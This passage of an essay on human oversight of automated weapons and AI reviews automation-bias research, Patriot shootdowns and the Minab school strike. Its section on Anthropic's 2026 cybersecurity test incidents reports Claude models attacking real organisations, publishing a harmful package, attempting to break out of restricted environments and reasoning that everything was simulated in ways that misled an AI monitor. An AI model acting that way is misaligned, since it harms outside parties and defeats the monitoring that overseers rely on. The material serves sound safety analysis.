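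These results do not imply that designers should make a machine less reliable to keep its operator alert. If the machine catches a share r of the malfunctions and the operator catches a share d of the rest, together they catch r + (1 − r)d. A routine that catches 87.5% does so without any help from the operator. With a routine that catches 56%, the operator would have to catch 71% of the remaining malfunctions to match that result, and 98% to match a routine that catches 99%. The variable condition produced better combined results in the experiment only because the automation in the two conditions was equally reliable on average.

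Two differences from air defence limit the comparison. First, the participants faced between two and seven failures every ten minutes, whereas a Patriot crew might go through a whole deployment without having to act on a wrong label. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also matter with reliability above 99%, but they did not test this. Second, the routine failed by giving no signal, whereas the Patriot computer failed in 2003 by wrongly reporting a missile, which drew the crew's attention to the place where the error was.

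### How much of the job the machine does

Other researchers have varied how much of a task they automate. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the general rule that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. This rule is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

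The rule rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with a colleague in 2014. In it, automation is higher in degree if the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Because the experiments measured such different things, the analysis uses rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show only whether one quantity tends to rise or fall with another.

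| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The damage was greatest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This figure is tentative because there were only six experiments and the researchers looked for the boundary after they had the results.

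Patriot's two settings fall on either side of this boundary. Automatic identification analyses information, while automatic engagement chooses and carries out an action. On this evidence, semi-automatic engagement should leave a crew better able to take over. But a "breakdown" in these experiments usually meant that the automation stopped and the person had to do the job by hand. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a system that kept working but produced a plausible but wrong identification at the analysis stage, before anyone had to choose an action.

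*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) tested a task closer to weapons use. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the person flying kept final control over releasing the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This supports keeping a person in the decision to fire, though a faster response on a monitoring task does not show that the person would reject a wrong target.

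Researchers dispute whether any of this holds for experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the rule with expert operators who performed realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experiments on simple tasks to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They share Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so that adding up findings from simple tasks will not show how a control room behaves.

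Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. The trade-off is well supported for novices doing simplified tasks, but it remains an open question for experienced people in a setting as complicated as a Patriot battalion. Findings are inconsistent even for partly automated driving, which millions of people now do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier researchers found drivers' workload moved away from a suitable level under partial automation, while others found it was much the same as in manual driving.

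### Teaching people how a device works

In the classic experiments on the value of a mental model, people operated a device themselves rather than supervising automation. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1984) taught people to use a small control panel with switches and indicator lights. One group learned the procedures by rote. The other first learned how the device worked, with a story that it powered the weapon of a fictional spaceship. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and carried them out more quickly. They were also much more likely to find the shortcut when a procedure contained unnecessary steps.

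In a further experiment, people who knew how the device worked could largely infer the procedures. Kieras and Bovair then found that the helpful part of the teaching was the layout of the connections and the route that power took from one component to the next. The spaceship story and the general principles added little. An air defence trainer might conclude that operators need to know how a missing IFF reply or a steep descent leads to a particular label, and that a lecture on radar theory will not teach them this. However, the participants in these experiments did not have to decide whether to overrule a machine.

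In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, Sarter and Woods (1994) tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the Boeing 737's flight management system. The pilots flew a scenario on a simulator of the system, with events designed to expose gaps in their understanding. They managed routine tasks well. Their difficulties arose mostly in unusual situations with little time, where they lost track of the active mode or did not know how parts of the automation affected one another. Routine flying rarely exposes such gaps, so a pilot can gain years of experience without discovering them. Because the study did not change what the pilots knew, its results cannot show how much better they would have done with an accurate mental model.

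*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the most cited review on whether teaching helps people catch a machine's errors, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

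*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) suggests that the kind of training matters. The researchers trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. They told some students that the aid might fail, while others saw it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though complacency did not disappear. This fits the 1992 result, in which a warning alone did little, and the Patriot instructors' later practice of including incidents like those of 2003 in their courses.

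### When an explanation makes people worse at catching errors

An obvious remedy for operators who lack a correct mental model is a machine that shows its reasoning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from an AI system, which predicted each price from a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment, such as its size. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

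People who saw how the two-fact system worked were better at predicting what price it would give, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. When the system badly mispriced an unusual apartment, they were also less likely to correct the error than people who saw only the price. The researchers suspected that information overload made participants who saw the weights pay less attention to whether the apartment was unusual.

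The transparent system gave people a more accurate mental model of its output, yet they became worse at supervising it. To catch an error, a supervisor has to know when the output is likely to be wrong, and a list of weights does not directly show this. Designers therefore cannot assume that people will oversee a machine better because they can predict what it will do, though the experiment does not show that explanations always do harm.

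In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with AI systems that gave advice on written texts. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A Patriot display that listed the reasons for classifying a jet as a missile could easily have the same effect.

### Updates that make a correct mental model wrong

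People learn a machine's weaknesses when they are regular enough. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people make repeated decisions in a game with advice from an AI system that erred on a recognisable type of case. Participants learned where to overrule it. When the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one, the person and the machine together could do worse than before if the new system made mistakes on cases the old one had got right.

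An update that makes a system more accurate can still lower the combined accuracy of the system and its supervisor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old system is right in 80 of 100 cases and its 20 errors are all of one type. The supervisor has learned to take over cases of that type and gets 18 of the 20 right, so together they score 98. After the update, the system is right in 90 cases, but its ten errors fall outside that type. The supervisor still takes over the familiar 20 cases, gets 18 right, and accepts the system's other 80 answers, of which ten are wrong. The combined score falls to 88, even though the system alone has improved by ten points.

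Bansal and colleagues also showed that ordinary retraining on more data often introduces new errors of this kind, and proposed a method that penalises these errors. The method sometimes reduces accuracy slightly, but this may well be worthwhile for a weapon that people supervise, at least until the crew has had time to learn the new version.

Car makers already change the automation in customers' cars through software updates. Kahn and colleagues point out that drivers may learn of a new capability only from the written notes that come with an update, without any test or certificate. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer feature might not prevent misuse, and sent out an update that added alerts. Drivers could skip the summary of changes. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried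 their trust over to other systems, some of them less capable. A soldier who moves between versions of Patriot could make the same mistake.

### Automation bias in an aircraft identification task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment with a military task, surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the offered identification was right or wrong. The adviser had either "undergone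 extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it into one score. People with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top.

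The evidence for this curve is limited. The researchers measured participants' background in AI rather than assigning it, so people with high scores may have differed in other ways. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so few people were at the top of the scale. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be right. A more telling result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

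The researchers' description of the adviser mattered much less. The description of extensive testing raised the chance that participants would follow the algorithm by 1.7 percentage points, while making the aircraft harder to identify raised it by 3.5 points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The analysis covers only the easier aircraft, which a careful person could identify, and only cases in which the algorithm's answer differed from the participant's.

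| Result, as a share of disagreements | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares mix cases of right and wrong advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

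The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to resist advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for this difference in skill, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

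In both groups, rejecting good advice was by far the more common mistake. The cadets rejected good advice 229 times and followed bad advice 20 times. The advice in the experiment was right only about half the time, so a person who ignored all of it lost nothing on average, and the rejections may not reflect serious distrust of algorithms. Real equipment is usually right much more often, and a crew that ignored it would do badly.

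Kahn and colleagues also draw on two reviews relevant to the older laboratory findings. Lyell and Coiera reported in 2016 that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, which agrees with the flight simulation experiments. In 2025, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

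### How far the participants resemble weapon crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended recruiting members of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do such a task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The cadets' results weaken that argument, since they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But cadets also differ from Patriot operators, because they will become officers and few will spend years at a console.

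The limits of attention that Parasuraman and colleagues found in students probably apply to soldiers, because experts show complacency too. But the size of an effect in students is a poor guide to its size in a trained crew. Of the people studied, pilots are the most like weapons crews in their training and the complexity of their equipment, and Sarter and Woods's results make it very plausible that experienced operators hold mistaken beliefs about modes. However, pilots use their automation on every flight and learn from it. A Patriot crew may not see a real engagement before it faces a critical one, so it has had fewer chances to correct its mental model.

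The tasks differ as much as the people. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer harmed no one. Hawley and colleagues describe the air defence supervisor's main difficulties as losing track of a situation that builds up over time from many sources, and losing skills through lack of use, neither of which can develop in 12 minutes. The survey did not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no alert, and each person worked alone, without a battalion centre repeating the same false report.

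### What changes intervention more

So far, changing the machine has had larger measured effects than giving people information about it. Changing the pattern of a system's reliability took people from catching few of its failures to catching more than 80% of them, whereas reading a sentence about how well engineers had tested an algorithm shifted people's decisions by two to four percentage points. Showing people how a system reached its answer sometimes made them worse at correcting it.

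The comparison is not a fair test of knowledge, though, because most of the experiments gave people so little of it. Supervisors most need to know what kinds of cases the machine gets wrong, and a general warning, a note about testing and a list of weights all leave that out. People who had learned this from experience, as in Bansal and colleagues' game, overruled the machine in the right cases, but did worse when an update made their knowledge obsolete. The large effect of reliability also depended on how operators behaved. The gauges were equally easy to read in both conditions, but reliability changed how closely people thought they needed to watch them.

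A fair test would have to count how often a crew stops justified attacks as well as wrongful ones, since a crew can stop more wrongful attacks just by stopping more attacks. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators, measures discrimination, or how well the crew tells the two apart, as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of wrongful attacks the crew stops, F is the share of justified attacks it stops, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The figures in this table are invented.

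| Crew | Wrongful attacks stopped | Justified attacks stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special teaching | 50% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Warned that labels are often wrong | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Taught which labels are likely to be wrong | 80% | 14% | 1.9 |

The warning makes the second crew more reluctant to fire but no better at telling friend from missile. The Patriot crew that ignored fifteen missile tracks after the loss of the F/A-18 was in roughly this position. Only the third crew has learned something about when to doubt the machine. An experimenter who counted only wrongful attacks would rate the two forms of teaching equally good.

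No published experiment has used trained weapon crews to compare the effect of making a machine more reliable with the effect of improving operators' knowledge of its failures, while counting both kinds of intervention. In the closest experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on an automated flight task and also varied the automation's reliability. Training time is a poor measure of how well operators know a machine's failures, because someone can use a working machine for an hour without learning when it fails.

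The missing experiment would need four groups of crews. Half the crews would use software with broad criteria for labelling missiles, and half would use software with tighter criteria. Within each half, some crews would learn only that the labels can be wrong, while the others would learn which flight paths and equipment faults produce wrong labels. If each crew faced one false missile label, researchers would need about 80 crews to have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct interventions from 50% to 80%, whether from tighter criteria or more detailed training. Each crew could instead face several false labels, mixed with real missiles, in a day on a simulator, and researchers would then need considerably fewer crews.

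## Whether machine learning changes the answer

Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending Tornado met them, but anyone who had studied the criteria could have predicted that error. To build a machine learning system, engineers instead adjust a very large number of internal values until the system gives good answers on a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Engineers can measure how often the system errs on similar examples, but they cannot list the unfamiliar inputs on which it will fail.

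The main lesson of the Patriot shootdowns is weaker for learned systems. The Army could have taught its crews which labels to doubt, because its testers knew. With a learned system, there may be nobody who knows. Wood writes that such a system can be opaque because it has too many interacting parts for anyone to work through in practice, or because its method puts its reasoning beyond human understanding altogether.

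Wood also assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will set AI weapons cautiously, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer wrongful attacks. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles in 2003 erred toward wrongful attacks, so this assumption is not safe even for weapons that follow written rules.

### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

The most detailed public record of people misjudging a learned system comes from software testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which the company's AI system, Claude, broke into the computers of real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis of the first three.

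Each test gave Claude a fictional target to attack and a hidden piece of information to find. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

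The testers and Claude therefore shared a false belief, but Claude's actions kept turning up evidence against it. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but it treated the attack as permitted because the company shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research version of Claude checked whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and stopped only when it found that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

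Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a harmful software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, its reasoning described doing this on the real internet as "NOT okay", but then reached the conclusion that everything was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, its reasoning treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude, and called Claude's false belief arguably reasonable. In September it withdrew this judgement, writing that it should not have relied on Claude's account of its own beliefs. The company now describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever interpretation let the task continue.

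Several experiments led to the change. In one, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Claude clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. It called the results simulated after 72% of its actions, and after the rest it did not address whether they were real.

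Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence, in effect performing the counterfactual test. At the point where Claude was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which Claude acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took the out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped Claude from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations. The false belief was part of the cause, but Claude proceeded just as often when it acknowledged that the belief might be false.

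Both explanations of supervisory failure apply here. If the testers had known about the connection, they would have cut it, and Anthropic thinks that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented all four incidents. But a system that weighed the evidence properly would have avoided much of the harm even with testers who didn't know about the connection. The testers, who were the people best placed to understand Claude, also misunderstood it, because Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

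Anthropic was investigating its own product, much as the Navy investigated itself after it shot down Flight 655. Anthropic's second conclusion is easier to trust than its first because it is more critical of the company. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate inquiry.

### Four reasons why learned systems are hard to predict

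*Unfamiliar conditions.* *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists questions for designers to ask about an AI system before anyone relies on it, including whether its performance declines gradually or collapses at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on image recognition in Maven, the US military's main AI targeting program. Human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe Maven now, but they show how far a system's accuracy in difficult conditions can fall below its average.

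An operator can learn that an AI system is unreliable in bad weather, just as a Patriot crew can learn that their system is unreliable when an aircraft's transponder is dead. The conditions that misled Claude were harder to anticipate. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It suspects that training contributed, because most of Claude's practice tasks are simulations. A habit of assuming that a task is simulated would usually have been correct in training, so it would have attracted little attention.

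*Small changes in the input.* Larwood and colleagues call a system unstable if a slight change in its input greatly changes its output. Their example is a light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. Engineers can prevent the flicker by requiring a larger change before the light switches back. Learned systems can have similar boundaries that nobody has identified, and an adversary can search for them.

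Anthropic replayed runs of Mythos 5 with an inserted reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 55% when it had taken one further step since the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three. A supervisor who saw the model obey the reminder once could easily have expected it to keep doing so for the rest of the run.

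Written rules can also be unstable. The Tornado crossed one of Patriot's classification boundaries when it began to descend, and might have crossed back if the crew had waited. But Patriot's engineers could look up where the boundary was, which engineers can't do with a machine-learned system.

*Random sampling.* Language models, AI systems that produce text, usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same input can lead to different actions. In one episode, the internal research version of Claude stopped its attack when it discovered that the target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this decision as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases.

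Chance makes single actions unpredictable, but their rate may still be predictable. If a system does something harmful in 1% of runs, its supervisor can be fairly confident that the next run will be harmless, but there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in 100 runs. Developers can remove most of the randomness by having the system always choose its most probable output, which would make its mistakes repeatable but no easier to foresee the first time.

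*Updates.* Experiments have shown that updating an AI system can make its supervisor's knowledge of it obsolete, even when the new version is more accurate. Anthropic's tests of successive versions of Claude suggest how large the changes between versions can be. One test recreated the July incidents with an impossible hacking task, and the other gave Claude ordinary coding work that it could finish only by breaking out of its restricted environment.

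| Version of Claude | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking test | Tried to break out during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, but the comparisons are still useful. Someone who had learned what to expect from Opus 4.7 would have badly underestimated how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. Results on one test also don't predict results on the other. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the hacking task but better on the coding work, and Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out but still took harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs.

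Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The second was trained without those tasks, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version because its slightly worse scores on tests of conduct were within the usual variation. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. The tests had detected the difference between the versions but did not show how much it mattered.

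Of the four, unfamiliar conditions most strongly support the view that machine learning changes the answer. The other three also affect learned systems more than systems with written rules, but an operator can plan for them by repeating tests, distrusting borderline cases and relearning the system after each update. Unfamiliar conditions can cause failures that nobody has found yet, so operators cannot be taught about them in advance. Older weapons can also fail in unexpected ways. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 came from a system with written rules, and nobody could explain it at the time.

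### What people expect of language models

Studies of language models suggest that supervisors do not hold back in expectation of unpredictable behaviour. If they did, such behaviour would lead to few mistaken beliefs.

*Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants learned whether a question had been answered correctly, then judged whether the same respondent would get a different question right, producing about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the AI systems' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable systems such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

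An example with invented numbers shows how this result can arise. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so that using an AI system is worthwhile only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A weak system gets 60% of all questions right. People notice its mistakes and do not use it, so they lose nothing. A stronger system gets 95% of legal questions right but only 70% of tax questions. People who have seen its legal answers assume that it is as good at tax and use it for both. Over 100 questions of each kind, they gain 50 points on law and lose 200 on tax. They end up worse off than people with the weak system, even though the stronger system is more accurate in both subjects.

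The systems in that study are now old, and later ones make fewer mistakes. But the example suggests that greater accuracy may not solve the problem, because people's trust in a system may grow faster than its abilities.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in an AI system's answers with the confidence implied by the system's internal probabilities. Participants read the system's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the system's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

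The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the system's internal confidence. People estimated the reliability of its answers more accurately and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers were no more reliable than before, so the improvement came entirely from correcting people's beliefs about them. The system already contained much of the information needed for supervision, but its ordinary explanations did not convey it.

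Neither study involved weapons or people who supervised an AI system for a living. Professional supervisors may learn more about a system's weaknesses, but Anthropic's testers study Claude full time and still misjudged it. Larwood and colleagues describe how a poor mental model can also lead to the opposite error. In their hypothetical example, an air traffic controller receives landing recommendations that keep changing or take too long to understand. The controller may start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

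### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most other accounts agree that at least 120 of the dead were children. Critics quickly blamed AI, because the US military had used it to choose targets on a larger scale than before.

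The Maven Smart System brings satellite images, radar and intelligence reports together on one screen, but does not fire weapons. According to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, and that Maven uses language models such as Claude to search and summarise documents. Because people approve Maven's suggestions, it is closer to Patriot's semi-automatic mode than to the automatic one.

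The Pentagon has not published an explanation. It opened a formal investigation in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026). On 23 October, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

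The public therefore knows about the cause only from journalists and their mostly unnamed sources. They most consistently claim that the military used old information. Futurism cites a New York Times report of a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources say the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

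Reports disagree about whether anyone had a chance to correct the data. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the analyst's note because its computer systems did not share information. Sgourdou (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that military personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database. The school was a hidden state if the note never reached the people planning the strike, but if they knew that many entries were out of date and trusted this one anyway, they had a mistaken model of their database. Both could be true of different people.

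The role of AI is even less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human error, saying that analysts had failed to spot the changes and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises another part of Bloomberg's reporting, in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline overstates this, since AI was one of four factors and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

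These accounts can be reconciled. If the database listed the compound as a military site, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed. A simple program with written rules would have done the same. So far, the best-known mistake involving an AI targeting aid offers almost no evidence that learned systems are unpredictable. It seems similar to the loss of the Tornado, where incorrect information produced a plausible target and reviewers had no obvious reason to object.

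Reviewers normally check a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Albergotti, they can flag an anomaly for image-comparison software to examine, but someone who sees only old information has little reason to flag anything. A reviewer who knew how old the underlying intelligence was might have asked for a new image. It is not public whether Maven displayed that age, so the counterfactual test cannot yet be applied with confidence.

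Speed may have made such checks less likely. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A single official approving all of them over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, not much longer than the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. Many people shared the work, and analysts had examined fixed sites in advance, so the actual time per target was probably longer. But at the same error rate, a longer target list also contains more errors. If one entry in 500 was dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would include about two such entries.

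Officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably right, but it does little to explain why the decision was wrong. A person also made the final decision to fire at Flight 655. Lawfare describes a Pentagon programme begun in 2022 to prevent such mistakes. The programme had hired about 166 people, and its plan included using AI to reduce the risk to civilians. If the reported staffing cuts affected this work, the military increased the number of targets while reducing the number of people who checked them.

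### What tests and interpretability can tell a supervisor in advance

The simplest way to anticipate an AI system's behaviour is to run it many times and count its failures. If it never fails in n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A run of 150 clean tests therefore suggests a rate below 2%. Ruling out a rate of one in 20,000 with the same confidence takes about 60,000 clean tests.

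This reasoning works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a system is harmless except in a situation that arises once in 10,000 runs, where it does harm 80% of the time. A tester who ran 10,000 ordinary tests would have a 45% chance of seeing no failure, but a supervisor who met that situation would face an 80% chance of harm. These numbers are invented, but Claude's record is similar. Anthropic found only six harmful runs among the 141,000 it reviewed in July, yet Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs once Anthropic recreated the conditions.

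Artificial tests also may not show how their subjects would act in a real situation, because the subjects can recognize the test. Whenever the newer versions of Claude did harm in the recreated task, their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated. The test therefore cannot show whether they would behave well on the real internet or would again mistake it for a simulation. Patriot exercises have the same problem, because soldiers know that nobody will die if they fire.

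Interpretability research tries to avoid this by examining what happens inside the system instead of what it does. Anthropic used one tool that turns Claude's internal activity into paragraphs of ordinary language and another that scores how closely the activity matches particular words. The results gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were more confident than its internal state. But the first tool's descriptions can contain invented details, and the second tool produces only single-word scores. Anthropic still puts more trust in Claude's written reasoning and answers to questions, partly because researchers have more experience with them. It also used these tools after the fact, on episodes it already knew had gone wrong. A supervisor could not yet use them to watch for warnings.

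Written reasoning is easier to use, but it can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic gave records of the incidents to an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. People in the experiments on explanations were misled in much the same way. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. In the case of the internal research version, the monitor detected the harm only because the model's reasoning had mentioned it.

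Testing is more useful for identifying the kinds of situation in which a system goes wrong. In all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, Claude became harder to redirect the longer it continued on a course it had chosen. Impossible tasks and vague limits on what it could attack also made trouble more likely. A supervisor who knows this can watch long runs more carefully and intervene early, even without being able to predict any particular action. Hawley found the same limit in predicting Patriot operators' errors. However, Anthropic learned most of this about Claude only after the incidents.

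## Rules and design measures for overseeing automated weapons and AI

A rule for automated weapons can assign responsibility for preventing wrongful attacks to the engineers who build the weapon, its operators, or the commanders who decide where to use it. All three groups contributed to the shootdowns, so a rule aimed at only one of them will miss some of the causes.

### The Red Cross proposal and the UN text

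Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines these as weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

The scope of a ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on who must be able to predict their behavior. An engineer who had studied Patriot's criteria could have foreseen that the system might mistake a descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, but the crew at the console had no such knowledge. Patriot would pass a test based on what its manufacturer can predict more easily than one based on what its operators can predict.

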